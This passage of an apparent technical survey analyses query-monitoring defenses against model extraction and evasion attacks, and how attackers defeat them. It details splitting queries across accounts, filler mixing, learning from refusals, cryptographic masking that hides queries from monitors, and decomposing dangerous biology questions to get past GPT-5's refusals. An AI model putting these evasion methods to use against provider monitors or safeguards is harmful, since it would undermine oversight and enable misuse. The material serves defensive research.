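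However, the test conditions helped the detector. In many pairings, the honest queries came from a single narrow task, such as classifying film reviews, while the attack queries came from Wikipedia text. Customers of a general chatbot ask about almost anything, so extraction queries would stand out less among theirs.

### How many queries a detector needs

An attacker who sends only a few queries from each account can hide even from a well-designed detector, because small samples are noisy. Suppose a detector gives each query a score. Honest queries score 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 1, and attack queries score *d* higher on average, with the same spread. If *d* is 0.5, one query is almost no evidence of an attack, since many honest queries score higher than the typical attack query. But the average of an account's *n* scores has a standard deviation of 1/√*n*, so the attacker's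 accounts become easier to distinguish from honest ones as each account sends more queries.

The number of queries needed is about

*n* = ((*z*₁ + *z*₂)/*d*)²

where *z*₁ depends on how many false alarms the provider accepts and *z*₂ on how many attackers it is willing to miss. For one false alarm per 1,000 honest accounts and 5 percent of attackers missed, they are 3.09 and 1.64, which gives *n* ≈ 22.4/*d*². The detector then needs about 90 queries if *d* is 0.5 and about 2,240 if *d* is 0.1. Each halving of the difference quadruples the number.

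Below 90 queries, the chance of detection falls off gradually. The table shows what happens to an attack of 1,800 queries, with *d* at 0.5, when the attacker divides it among more and more accounts:

| Queries per account | Accounts needed | Chance of a flag per account | Accounts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 20 | 95% | 19 |
| 40 | 45 | 53% | 24 |
| 20 | 90 | 20% | 18 |
| 10 | 180 | 7% | 12 |
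| 5 | 360 | 2% | 9 |

Some attackers will not care if their accounts are flagged, since they keep the answers they already have. Their cheapest plan may be to use each account until the provider closes it. Attackers have reason to stay hidden if the provider responds in some other way. Juuti and colleagues suggest returning the second or third most likely label to a suspected attacker, which would spoil the copied model without alerting the attacker. An attacker who fears this has to keep each account well below 90 queries and buy many more accounts.

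Measuring how much an account has learned has the same problem. Tang, Dai and colleagues (2024) concluded in *ModelGuard* that this method cannot stop attackers who divide their queries among several users. They also doubted the other detectors' premise that attackers' queries have a different distribution from honest ones, calling it a strong assumption.

### Mixing attack queries with ordinary ones

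An attacker can also shrink the difference between accounts by sending ordinary queries as filler. If a share *a* of an account's queries belongs to the attack, its average score rises by only *a* × *d*, and the detector needs 22.4/(*a*²*d*²) queries. For *d* = 0.5 this gives:

| Attack share | Queries before detection | Attack queries among them |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90 | 90 |
| 10% | 9,000 | 900 |
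| 1% | 900,000 | 9,000 |

If only 1 percent of an account's queries are part of the attack, the detector needs 10,000 times as many queries as it does for an account that sends only attack queries. The attacker gets 100 times as many useful answers from each account, but pays for 99 filler queries per useful answer.

The calculation assumes that queries are independent, that the attack share stays constant, that the filler looks just like honest traffic, and that attack queries differ from honest ones only in how often each kind occurs. If some attack queries are of a kind that no honest user sends, a single one is enough to identify the account, and the number of queries needed for detection grows only as 1/*a*. An attacker who sends such queries therefore gains much less from mixing in filler.

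The remaining assumption, that all honest accounts have the same average score, favors the provider because real customers differ. Suppose honest accounts' true averages vary with a standard deviation of 0.1. A 10 percent attack share raises an account's average score by 0.05, half that spread. If the detector falsely flags one in 1,000 honest accounts, it would catch about 0.5 percent of accounts with that attack share, however many queries it collected.

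Experiments also show that detection falls when attack queries make up a smaller share of a window or the window is shorter. With windows of 1,500 queries, the 2026 language-model detector flagged 93.7 percent of windows with a 10 percent attack share and 59.0 percent of those with a 5 percent share. On the five-pairing subset, cutting the window from 1,500 queries to 100 lowered detection at a 10 percent share from 93.6 to 4.8 percent. An attacker could therefore combine splitting and mixing by sending 10 attack queries and 90 ordinary ones from each of 100 accounts. The attacker would collect 1,000 answers to attack queries, and by these figures the detector would flag about five of the accounts.

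Sadeghzadeh and colleagues gave the attackers in their experiment 1,000 normal images to use as filler. HODA caught fewer attackers at first, but its detection rate recovered in most cases as the number of queries per account rose, up to 4,000. The exception was Knockoff Nets against the CIFAR-10 classifier with 90 percent filler, where HODA still missed many attackers.

The attacker can also choose attack queries that resemble honest ones, with some loss of quality. In one test on film reviews, this lowered the language-model detector's success at a 5 percent share from 84 to 70 percent and the copied model's accuracy from 76 to 67 percent.

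A patient attacker may also be able to contaminate the provider's sample of honest traffic. When the researchers added enough attack queries to make up 1 percent of that sample, detection at a 5 percent share fell from 60 to 31 percent. When attack queries made up 5 percent of the sample, the detector flagged 63 percent of honest windows, so a provider would probably have had to switch it off.

### What evasion costs the attacker

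Defenders can reply that a detector is useful if it makes the attacker buy more accounts. Like a ban rule, a detector that catches a pure attack account after *N* queries limits each such account to *N* queries in total. This adds *c*/*N* to the attacker's cost per query, where *c* is the identity cost. If *N* is 100, an account costs $1 and a query costs one cent, the attacker's cost per query doubles to two cents.

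Zhang, Chen and Wagner reported that SEAT multiplied the number of accounts needed to extract a model by between 3.8 and 16, even when the attacker adapted to the detector. That increase is useful if accounts are expensive, but if they cost a few cents each, needing 16 times as many will not deter anyone who thinks the model is worth copying.

Mixing limits the gain as accounts become more expensive. An account with an attack share *a* lasts for *N*/*a*² queries, of which *N*/*a* are useful. If each query costs *p*, the attacker pays

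*p*/*a* + *ca*/*N*

for each useful answer. The first term is the price of the query and its filler, and the second is the answer's share of the account. The cheapest choice is *a* = √(*pN*/*c*), and the cost is then 2√(*pc*/*N*). (If accounts cost less than *pN*, mixing does not pay and the attacker only splits.)

With *N* = 90, *p* = $0.01 and accounts that cost $1, the attacker's best attack share is 95 percent, and each useful answer costs about 2 cents. If accounts cost $100, a pure attack would cost $1.12 per answer, but the attacker can lower this to 21 cents by cutting the attack share to 9.5 percent and sending about 10,000 queries from each account. Making accounts 100 times as expensive therefore raises the cost of an answer only tenfold. Similarly, a detector that needs a quarter as many queries only doubles the attacker's cost.

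An attacker who resells access to the model may also get filler for free by hiding attack queries among those of paying customers. The attacker then pays only for the accounts and the attack queries.

### Detectors that look beyond one account

Some newer detectors ignore accounts altogether. *SAME* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) scores each query separately because a detector that relies on each user's history fails when the attacker uses several accounts. It trains a network to fill in missing parts of the provider's training images. The network does this badly for unfamiliar images, so a large error is a sign of an attack. To catch variation attacks, whose images are close to real ones, *SAME* also trains a separate classifier on the reconstructed images. This classifier labels the reconstruction of each query, and the score rises if its label differs from the original model's.

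Splitting and mixing make no difference to such a score, but each decision rests on a single query, without the benefit of averaging. On handwritten digits, the detector flagged 1.3 percent of honest queries when set to catch 95 percent of Knockoff Nets queries. On CIFAR-10, it flagged 44 percent of honest queries to catch the same proportion. If one query in 100 came from an attacker, only about 2 percent of the flagged CIFAR-10 queries would be the attacker's, so a provider could hardly refuse them all. Xie and colleagues also propose a milder response, in which the user's computer must solve a puzzle before it receives the answer, with harder puzzles for higher scores.

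Other detectors compare accounts with one another. *FDINet* (2023), by Yao, Li and colleagues, measures how far each query lies from typical training images of the predicted class in the classifier's internal representation. Accounts running the same extraction method produced similar patterns of distances, which let the researchers identify cooperating accounts with more than 91 percent accuracy. In their comparison, they credited none of ten earlier defenses with handling distributed attacks, although Kesarwani and colleagues had measured the combined knowledge of cooperating accounts. An attacker could weaken the matching of accounts by method by using a different one with each account.

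ADAGE, from 2025, still examines one user at a time, while the 2026 language-model detector can take a window from one account, a group of accounts or the whole service. Taking queries from the whole service keeps attackers from evading detection just by splitting their queries among accounts, but it dilutes the attack in everyone else's traffic. If an attacker sends 0.1 percent of all queries, the mixing formula gives a requirement of about 90 million queries, for the same *d* of 0.5. Pooling helps much more if the provider can first work out which accounts belong together, or which queries resemble one another. Pooling also creates a privacy problem. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues, 2023) showed that many filters combine information across users to resist Sybil attacks, and that an attacker can probe such a filter to find out what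 other people have asked.

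## Detectors that compare queries across all accounts

The queries in an evasion attack are near-copies of one another, so a provider can search for them in each account's history or in a shared log of all accounts' recent queries. Shared-log detectors use the second method, so spreading the near-copies over many accounts doesn't help the attacker.

### One history per account

In 2019, Chen and colleagues became the first to use query histories against evasion attacks. Their detector keeps a separate history for each account and works as follows:

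1. A small neural network, the encoder, turns each image into a list of 256 numbers. The researchers trained it to give nearly the same list to an image and to a rotated, shifted or brightened copy, and very different lists to unrelated images.
2. The detector stores the lists for an account's recent queries.
3. When a new query arrives, the detector finds the 50 stored lists closest to it and calculates their average distance from it.
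4. If the average falls below a threshold, the provider closes the account, either at once or after a random number of further queries.

The researchers chose the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1 percent of CIFAR-10's training images if one user sent them all in random order.

They then counted how many accounts each attack uses up before it succeeds on one image:

| Attack | Success rate | Queries | Accounts used up | Queries per account |
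|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 100% | 325,200 | 6,377 | 51 |
| Boundary Attack | 100% | 14,720 | 288 | 51 |
| NES with disguised queries | 76% | 13,400 | 97 | 138 |
| Attack through a local copy | 14% | 8,192 | 82 | 100 |

NES estimates the gradient from many random changes around one point, and the Boundary Attack moves along the decision boundary. Both lose an account every 51 queries, the fastest possible rate, because the detector needs 50 stored queries before it can judge the next one. The last two attacks are adapted to the detector. One uses a neural network to alter each query so that it looks unrelated to the others but usually keeps its label. The other trains a rough copy of the classifier around a single image and attacks the copy. This second attack succeeds less often, even though it has the easier goal of producing the most likely wrong label.

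Google charged $1.50 per 1,000 image queries at the time, so the 13,400 queries of the disguised attack cost about $20. The detector adds $97 to that bill if an account costs $1, and less than $5 if an account costs five cents.

The researchers also calculated what the same attack would require from someone who had only one account and wanted to keep it. If the provider deletes each query after 100 hours, the attacker has to wait for the history to clear 97 times, which takes more than a year. If the provider instead keeps the last 10,000 queries, the attacker can flush the history with random images, but this takes about 970,000 queries and $1,500.

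An attacker with many accounts can avoid both the wait and the extra queries by abandoning each account before the detector's first check, which also works against PRADA. With up to 50 queries per account, 295 accounts could run the Boundary Attack without being flagged. The label-only attack by Liu, Zhang and colleagues often succeeds within 36 queries, so it may need only one account.

*Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (Zheng, Feng and colleagues, 2022) uses the same detector against attackers who make someone else's classifier perform a different task. There too, the detector only forces the attacker to keep opening accounts. *The Adaptive Arms Race* (2023) points out that such defenses assume the provider can tie each query to a particular actor and that the actors hardly cooperate.

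### Blacklight and the shared log

Li and colleagues dropped this assumption. Their detector, Blacklight, reduces every image to a small fingerprint and compares it with the fingerprints of all users' recent queries:

1. Blacklight rounds each pixel value, which runs from 0 to 255, to a coarse scale with steps of 50. Most tiny changes disappear.
2. It writes the values in one long row and cuts the row into overlapping segments of 20 values, each starting one place after the last. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values and gives 3,053 segments.
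3. It puts each segment, together with a secret random value, through a cryptographic hash function. The function turns a segment into a number that looks random. The same segment always gives the same number, and no one can feasibly work back from the number to the segment.
4. It sorts the numbers and keeps the top 50 as the image's fingerprint.
5. It looks for a stored fingerprint, from any account, that shares more than 25 of these 50 numbers. If it finds one, it refuses the query.
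6. Every day or two, the provider deletes all fingerprints and changes the secret value.

A change to one rounded value affects at most 20 of the 3,053 segments, so two near-copies have almost all their numbers in common. Blacklight sorts the numbers before choosing which to keep, so it keeps mostly the same ones for both. If it kept 50 at random from each image, even two identical images would share fewer than one on average. An attacker who doesn't know the secret value cannot predict which segments will be in the fingerprint.

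Li and colleagues ran five attacks against classifiers for handwritten digits, traffic signs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Blacklight detected every attack before it succeeded. It detected four of the five after two to seven queries on average and flagged more than 95 percent of their queries. The Boundary Attack starts from a different image and approaches the target slowly, so detection took 19 to 48 queries, and Blacklight flagged between 62 and 95 percent of the attack's queries. When the service refused all flagged queries, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. Blacklight wrongly flagged fewer than 0.1 percent of the images in the standard test sets.

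Switching accounts no longer helps, because the detector compares a new account's first query with the fingerprints of queries from the old accounts. In effect, the provider limits how many similar images all accounts together can send about one picture. The provider can refuse a query without knowing who sent it, so it doesn't need to ban anyone, and an honest user who triggers a false alarm loses one answer but keeps the account.

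For comparison, Li and colleagues ran the same five attacks on CIFAR-10 against the detector that keeps a separate history for each account. It flagged fewer than 2 percent of the attack queries, because it clears its history after each detection and needs 50 new queries to start again. Attackers who continued from other accounts succeeded 78 to 100 percent of the time. But this comparison treats accounts as free. A typical HopSkipJump attack on this classifier takes 957 queries, so it would have used about 19 accounts, which might satisfy a provider whose accounts are expensive.

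An attacker can send queries until the service refuses one, wait for the provider's periodic reset to delete the fingerprints, and continue. Li and colleagues found that the fastest of their attacks then needed 1,125 queries and 1,092 resets, or about three years at one reset a day. Using more accounts does not shorten this, because the service checks them all against the same log. But the attacker gets roughly one useful answer per reset, so an attack that needs only 36 queries might finish in about five weeks. Storing the fingerprints for longer would slow it down.

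### A shared log for malware detection

*MalProtect* (Rashid and Such, 2023) applies the shared log to classifiers that judge whether a program is harmful. These classifiers use a long list of yes-or-no features, such as whether the program calls a certain system function. The attacker changes a harmful program until the classifier labels it harmless, but must keep it working. Because one attacker may control many accounts, MalProtect ignores who sent each query and examines the last 10,000 queries across all users.

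Similarity between queries is weak evidence of an attack on a malware detector, because attackers can copy many features at once from harmless programs, so successive versions may differ a great deal. MalProtect therefore also scores how many features a query shares with the nearest one in the log, whether it has an unusual number of features, and how badly a neural network trained on ordinary programs reproduces it. A small model combines these scores with the query's similarity to its nearest match to predict whether an attack is under way. If it predicts one, the service answers "malware", which looks to the attacker like any other failed attempt.

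In one test, the attackers had the classifier's training data. They evaded classifiers without a query monitor in 84 to 94 percent of cases on average, depending on the collection of programs. Adding the monitor MalProtect reduced that average to between 5 and 13 percent, and MalProtect detected attacks after two to six queries. With adapted versions of PRADA and of Chen and colleagues' detector, the average was between 19 and 70 percent. Knowing exactly how MalProtect worked did not help an attacker much.

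The shared log probably explains only part of MalProtect's performance. The score that most influenced its decisions compares a query with the training data and doesn't depend on the log. The log also holds only 10,000 queries. A service that receives 10 million queries a day would replace all of them in under 90 seconds, so an attacker who waited 90 seconds between queries would never have two in the log at once. Rashid and Such found that 100 queries are usually enough for this kind of attack, which would take about two and a half hours at that pace.

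### What a shared log costs

Honest users also send similar images. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, tested Blacklight on stills from fixed cameras, in which the background barely changes. They gave it 100 sequences of 50 queries of each of four kinds, once with the recommended settings and once with settings tuned for overall accuracy. On the ImageNet classifier, it flagged this many:

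| Sequences | Recommended settings | Tuned settings |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 100 | 41 |
| Random photographs | 18 | 0 |
| One photograph with random noise | 76 | 0 |
| Successive camera stills | 96 | 0 |

The tuned settings removed the false alarms but missed more than half of the attacks. The CIFAR-10 results were similar, except that Blacklight never flagged the random photographs. Li and colleagues measured a much lower false-alarm rate, but they used test sets of distinct pictures, so a provider whose customers run security cameras could not rely on it.

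Sharing the log also makes chance matches more frequent. If two unrelated honest images match with probability *e*, a new image triggers a false alarm with probability of about *e* times the number of stored images. To keep this at one in 1,000, *e* can be one in a million if the detector searches one account's last 1,000 queries, but it has to be one in 10 billion if it searches 10 million queries from all accounts. A shared log therefore needs a much stricter definition of a match.

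A Blacklight fingerprint takes up about 1,600 bytes, so a service with 10 million queries a day would need about 16 gigabytes for each day of queries it keeps. Searching the log can be a larger burden than storing it. Blacklight looks up the hash numbers directly, so its search time barely grows with the log. MalProtect compares each new query with the whole log, which takes 0.4 to 0.6 seconds at worst when the log holds 10,000 queries and proportionally longer when it holds more.

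The most awkward drawback is the loss of privacy. In a 2023 study of privacy side channels, Debenedetti and colleagues tested filters including Blacklight. If Blacklight refuses an image, the user learns that its log already holds a very similar one. The researchers sent 1,000 CIFAR-10 images to stand in for other users' queries, then submitted them again along with 1,000 new ones. The refusals identified all 1,000 earlier queries, with no mistakes.

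This method can only confirm a guess, since the user must already have the image or a near-copy of it. That is still a serious leak if, for example, the image is a confidential medical scan. The leak lasts until the next reset, so a provider that keeps fingerprints longer to slow down attackers also exposes its users for longer. Returning false answers instead of refusals would hide the leak only from people who do not know the correct answer. Debenedetti and colleagues see a strong tension here between security and privacy. The perfect score also makes Blacklight refuse any user who sends the same picture twice, and the second of two strangers who send the same popular picture.

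### Attackers who learn from refusals

*Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Hooda and colleagues, 2023) showed that attackers can evade shared-log detectors even when the log records every query. The attacker learns from each refusal that two queries were too similar. After enough refusals, the attacker can estimate how far apart queries must be and adapt an existing attack to keep that distance.

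Lee and colleagues ran two attacks adapted in this way against Blacklight, using 20 images for each classifier. Neither succeeded on CIFAR-10 within 50,000 queries. On ImageNet, one succeeded on 35 percent of the images and the other on 55 percent. The successful runs averaged about 23,000 queries for the first attack and 41,000 for the second. Against an unprotected classifier, the attacks need roughly 20,000 to 24,000 and 30,000 to 35,000 queries, respectively, so Blacklight only slightly increased the number of queries when the adapted attacks worked. Twenty images are too few for precise rates, but enough to show that no one should expect the zero percent success rate from the original tests to hold against attackers who know about the detector.

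Blacklight makes this kind of learning easy because a refused attacker loses one query, whereas a banned attacker would lose an account. Chen and colleagues calculated that an attacker who studies their encoder by watching which accounts get closed learns at most about 5.6 bits of information per closed account, the equivalent of fewer than six yes-or-no answers. They expected such an attacker to need thousands of accounts. A provider could combine the two methods by refusing near-copies from anyone and closing accounts that collect too many refusals. The cost of new accounts would then matter again, but customers with fixed cameras would be among the first to lose theirs.

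The provider can also respond by counting less similar queries as matches, but then more honest queries match too. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, worked out how closely detection and false alarms are tied together. Their simplest model treats an image as a list of numbers and rounds each to the nearest whole number. Two images match if they round to the same list. Honest images lie close to different whole-number points, which is the best case for the defender, and the attacker adds random noise with standard deviation β to one of them. For an image that consists of a single number, the detection rate is at most

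1 − 2(1 − Φ(0.5/β)) × (1 − *f*)

where *f* is the false-alarm rate and Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*. The factor 2(1 − Φ(0.5/β)) is the chance that the noise exceeds half a unit, enough to carry a number from the middle of its interval into the next one. With false alarms at 0.1 percent, the detection rate can be at most 95 percent if β is 0.25, 68 percent if β is 0.5 and 38 percent if β is 1. Accepting false alarms on 10 percent of honest queries raises the middle figure only to 71 percent.

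The researchers then proved a bound for detectors that measure distances between fingerprints. To keep false alarms low, the provider must set a small matching distance, which limits how many noisy copies the detector can catch. However, the bound depends on the average distance between two honest images and has little effect until the attacker's noise is about that large. Real attacks use far less noise, so the proof shows the direction of the trade-off but gives little information about its size.

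Hooda and colleagues tested Blacklight and a similar fingerprint detector, PIHA, on up to a million images from each of two collections. Catching more attack queries with either detector meant accepting more false alarms, and the trade-off worsened as the attacker added more noise. On ImageNet, both detectors did poorly when the noise's standard deviation exceeded about 1 percent of the pixel range.

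### Using the order of the answers

Lee and colleagues accept many false matches at first, then use the classifier's confidence scores to filter them out. An attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers, so the scores should drift as the attack proceeds. A fixed camera also sends similar pictures, but random flickering in the scene should move their scores up and down without a pattern. Only the provider needs to see the scores, so the method also works against attackers who receive only labels.

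The detector groups similar queries from the whole stream, using a loose form of fingerprint matching. It adds secret randomness to the rounding to make it harder for an attacker to learn where the limit lies. When a group reaches 15 queries, the detector takes the label of the first one and lists the score each query in the group received for that label. It then applies the Ljung–Box test, a standard check for whether values in a series depend on earlier ones. If such a pattern would arise by chance less than 2.5 percent of the time, the detector flags the group.

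On the 400 sequences that had been difficult for Blacklight, the new detector flagged all 100 attacks and none of the 300 others, for both classifiers. The researchers also hid the first 50 queries from each of 20 attacks in a stream of 7,000 benign images, 2,000 of them camera stills. The detector found nearly all the attack queries. On ImageNet, 6 percent of the queries it flagged were benign, compared with 42 percent for Blacklight. Attacks adapted to use refusals as feedback needed about twice as much noise to get past the new matching step as to get past Blacklight, and none succeeded within 50,000 queries.

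The detector needed an average of 20 queries to identify an attack on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet, but some 2026 attacks finish in fewer. The camera stills may also have been an easy case. When a car photographs a traffic sign while approaching it, the classifier's confidence probably rises steadily as the sign gets larger. The Ljung–Box test would detect a pattern there too, even without an attack.

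### Tasks split into harmless-looking parts

These image detectors all look for queries that resemble one another. Someone misusing a language model can avoid sending similar queries by splitting a forbidden task into different questions that each look harmless. For example, scammers applying for jobs under false identities have asked models to draft cover letters and answer interview questions, as honest applicants do.

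In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (earlier titled *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries*), Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) measured how much this helps. Their attacker uses a weak model that will answer anything and a strong model that refuses harmful requests. The weak model breaks a harmful question into harmless-looking ones, sends these to the strong model and combines the answers.

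The researchers needed questions that the weak model could not answer and the strong model would refuse to answer. They generated 4,800 candidates and kept those that several capable models gave the same answer to, a cautious model refused, and weak models usually got wrong. This left 50 multiple-choice biology questions, and the attacker could query the strong model up to twelve times for each.

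When asked directly, OpenAI's GPT-5 correctly answered 1.3 percent of the questions because it refused nearly all of them. The best of four jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards) raised that share to 18.7 percent. Splitting the questions raised it to 45.3 percent, and to 50.6 percent after the researchers trained the weak model to write better partial questions. GPT-5 answered about half of the partial questions it received. For models that refused less, splitting had no clear advantage over jailbreaks. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 65 percent of the questions when asked directly, 89 percent with jailbreaks, and 82 percent with the better version of splitting.

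Monitors that judge one prompt at a time have trouble with this attack. Brown and colleagues found partial questions much harder to recognize than jailbreak prompts, and a language model's internal representations of the partial questions were mostly close to those of ordinary biology questions. They therefore proposed a monitor that records a user's queries and answers across separate conversations and blocks the user once the accumulated evidence points to misuse. They report that such monitors show promise where many existing defenses struggled.

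Attackers can escape this monitor by switching accounts. If they send twelve partial questions from twelve accounts, each record contains only one harmless question. A shared log like Blacklight's would not connect the questions, because they are not copies of one another and share only a purpose. The provider could instead search everyone's biology questions for sets that add up to something dangerous, but students and researchers ask many of the same questions.

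## What monitoring queries can and cannot detect in principle

An attacker with two accounts can hide a question completely if the model is simple enough. Suppose a model takes a string of bits *x* and returns one bit, *f*(*x*) = *w*·*x*. The secret string *w* picks out some positions of *x*, and the model returns 1 if an odd number of the picked bits are 1. Such a function is a parity. The attacker can learn *f*(*x*) without showing *x* to either account's monitor:

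1. The attacker draws a random string *r* and sends it from the first account.
2. The attacker flips the bits of *r* wherever *x* has a 1, and sends the result, *x* ⊕ *r*, from the second account.
3. The attacker adds the two answers, counting 1 + 1 as 0. The contribution of *r* cancels and leaves *f*(*x*).

For example, let *w* be 1011, *x* be 0010 and *r* be 1101. The first account sends 1101 and gets 0, and the second sends 1111 and gets 1. The sum is 1, so the attacker knows that the third bit of *w* is 1.

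Each account sends uniformly random strings, so monitoring a single account reveals nothing about *x*, however long it continues. A monitor that sees both accounts can detect the pair, because their two strings differ in only one position, while two random 100-bit strings differ in about 50.

This method works because the parity of a sum is the sum of the parities. Image classifiers have no such property. If an attacker adds random noise to a photograph, the label of the result gives almost no information about the photograph, so the method will not hide an evasion attack from Blacklight.

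An attacker also has no reason to hide its queries when the model is an exact parity. *Covert Quantum Learning* (Anand, Caro and colleagues, 2025) points out that random inputs are enough to learn a parity, and that the number needed grows only in proportion to the length of *w*. The attacker then solves the resulting equations. Related queries become valuable when the model only approximates a parity, because its errors make some of the equations wrong.

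### Spreading one question over many accounts

For such models, learning theorists use the Goldreich–Levin algorithm, which finds the parities that a function agrees with more often than chance. It sends pairs of related queries, each uniformly random on its own. *Locally Covert Learning* (Holmgren and Jawale, 2023) replaces the pairs with groups of *k* queries in which any *k* − 1 look like independent random strings. In the parity example, the attacker would draw *k* − 1 random strings and make the last query the sum of *x* and all of them, so anyone who misses even one query of the group sees only what look like random strings.

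In this setting, *k* servers each answer queries to the same function, and the learner splits each group of queries among all of them. Even if up to *k* − 1 servers combine what they see and have unlimited computing power, they learn no more about the function than they would from random inputs and their answers. The proof relies on no unproven assumptions and covers every Fourier-sparse function, for any fixed *k*. A Fourier-sparse function is a yes-or-no function of bits that can be written as a weighted sum of only a few parities, such as a shallow decision tree. Earlier work had achieved this only with two servers, and only for functions that depend on very few of their inputs.

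Holmgren and Jawale's result is about servers, and applying it to separately monitored accounts is an extension that they do not make. The mathematics carries over because every account gets its answers from the same model, but the reason for assuming that observers don't combine their records does not. That assumption comes from problems like private information retrieval, which Beimel and Ishai's *Information-Theoretic Private Information Retrieval* (2001) studies. In that problem, a user fetches an item from several copies of a database, and no server can tell which item as long as no more than a set number of servers collude. Separate companies might well keep their records apart, but a provider owns the records of all its accounts and can combine them at any time. The result therefore protects the attacker only from a provider that examines fewer than *k* of the attacker's accounts together.

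Holmgren and Jawale's query count grows exponentially with the size *k* of the groups the attacker hides from. Roughly, this is because if the model agrees with a parity on 75 percent of inputs, their correlation is 0.5, and the sum of *k* answers has a correlation of 0.5^*k* with the value the attacker wants. The attacker then needs about 4^*k* groups to detect that correlation above the noise.

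Larger groups are also harder to find in a shared log. Suppose the log holds 10 million random strings of 100 bits, and the monitor looks for groups of *k* strings that add up to one particular question. Some groups will do so by accident:

| Accounts (*k*) | Groups the attacker sends per question | Groups that match by accident |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | almost none |
| 4 | 256 | almost none |
| 5 | 1,024 | about 660 |
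| 6 | 4,096 | about 1.1 billion |

With four accounts, one match is close to proof of an attack. With five, the monitor could still notice an extra 1,024 matches. With six, the attacker adds 4,096 matches, too few to notice in a total that normally varies by tens of thousands. A provider that already knew which six accounts belonged together could test just those and easily find the pattern. These figures assume that honest customers also send random strings, an assumption that greatly favors the attacker.

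### Hiding from a provider that sees every query

In *Covert Learning*, Canetti and Karchmer (2021) asked whether a learner could hide what it is learning from an observer who sees every query and answer. One of their examples is a drug company that pays an outside laboratory to test compounds but does not want the laboratory to work out or resell the company's findings.

The definition of covert learning lets the observer see all queries and answers but limits it to polynomial-time computations, whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length. A second program, the simulator, gets only random inputs with their answers and must produce a fake record of the learner's queries. Learning is covert if no such observer can tell the fake record from the real one. This helps an attacker because the provider cannot distinguish the attacker from a customer who sends random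 inputs. There is little point in hiding the model from the provider, which already has it.

Their simplest method learns a parity that gives the wrong answer with probability 1/√*n*, where *n* is the length of the input:

1. The attacker sends *n* random strings and keeps the answers.
2. The attacker secretly picks a few of these strings, each with probability 1/√*n*, and adds them together.
3. The attacker flips a few bits of the sum, again each with probability 1/√*n*.
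4. The attacker adds the real question, a string with a single 1, and sends the result.
5. The attacker takes the answer and adds the stored answers to the strings picked in step 2.

Step 5 cancels the picked strings and leaves the answer to the real question, apart from errors from the flipped bits and the model's noise. The result is right only slightly more than half the time (Canetti and Karchmer prove a rate above 50.1 percent), so the attacker repeats the procedure with fresh masks and takes the majority answer.

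Without the flips in step 3, the provider could find the picked strings by solving *n* linear equations. The flips make the right-hand sides of some equations wrong, which turns finding the unknown bits into a problem called learning parity with noise (LPN). Cryptographers have long assumed that no efficient program can solve LPN, or even tell such equations from random ones. If they are right, the masked queries look random to any efficient program, even when examined all together.

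For inputs of 1,000 bits, an attacker who does not mask the queries needs about 9,000 of them to recover the whole parity with 99 percent confidence. By a rough calculation, an attacker who masks them needs more than 100 million. The definition does not require the attacker to hide this number, because the simulator forges a record with as many queries as the real one. A provider that cannot recognize the attack can therefore still limit the number of queries. At one cent per query, the masked attack would cost over $1 million, and a cap of 50,000 queries per account would force the attacker to open more than 2,000 accounts.

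Canetti and Karchmer also extended the masks to decision trees. In this attack, a single answer is useless even after unmasking, but the attacker can combine many answers to find which small parities the model correlates with, then build a copy from those parities. The attack works on any yes-or-no function of bits, though the copy is only guaranteed to be about as good as the best decision tree of moderate size. The proof needs a stronger assumption, that LPN is subexponentially hard.

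### The theorem on observational defenses

*Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (Karchmer, 2023) applied this to query monitors in general. Roughly, an observational defense tries to detect extraction from the distribution of a client's queries. It is complete if benign clients can use the model freely, and sound if it catches attackers before they can copy the model. The query detectors in the benchmark *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, including PRADA, are observational defenses. They have access to the submitted queries, but not to the attacker's training or the finished copy.

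Karchmer's theorem applies to models that can be computed by a decision tree whose size is polynomial in the input length. If the subexponential LPN assumption holds, no efficient observational defense for these models can be sound while also meeting a basic form of completeness.

Suppose a monitor blocked 1 percent of clients who send random inputs and 50 percent of attackers who use masks. Anyone could then run the monitor on a set of equations to judge whether they were noisy or random, which the assumption rules out. So the monitor must block both groups at nearly the same rate. This holds for any efficient monitor, whether it watches one account or the whole service, so a log shared across accounts does not help. The attacker does not need to know which monitor the provider uses.

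The theorem does not rule out using other evidence. A provider can still link two accounts that pay with the same card, even if their queries look random.

### LPN after the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The Exponential Time Hypothesis, from 1999, held that the time to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables, *n*. 3-SAT is the problem of finding values for yes-or-no variables that satisfy a list of conditions on up to three variables each. OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the hypothesis in October 2026. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) gives the running time of the new algorithms as 2^*O*(*n* log log *n*/√log *n*), where *O* stands for a constant factor. This is only slightly less than exponential. The paper also shows that many results built on the refuted hypothesis survive, slightly weakened, under an older and more cautious one.

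A 2003 algorithm showed that LPN isn't fully exponentially hard either, by solving it in time 2^*O*(*n*/log *n*). *Strongly Refuting Semirandom Linear Systems in Subexponential Time* (2026) says this algorithm is still the state of the art. The subexponential LPN assumption allows for algorithms of this kind. According to *Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN* (2026), the version behind the masks for decision trees assumes hardness at a scale of about 2^√*n*. For a million unknowns, leaving out constant factors, an algorithm would need to lower the exponent to about 1,000 to break that assumption. The 2003 algorithm reaches about 50,000, and the new 3-SAT algorithms reach about 970,000 on a 3-SAT problem of that size.

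Translating LPN into 3-SAT does not help either. Each random equation involves about half the unknowns, so writing out *n* equations directly takes on the order of *n*² variables. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) notes, in discussing other problems, that even *n* log *n* variables are too many for the new algorithms to give subexponential time.

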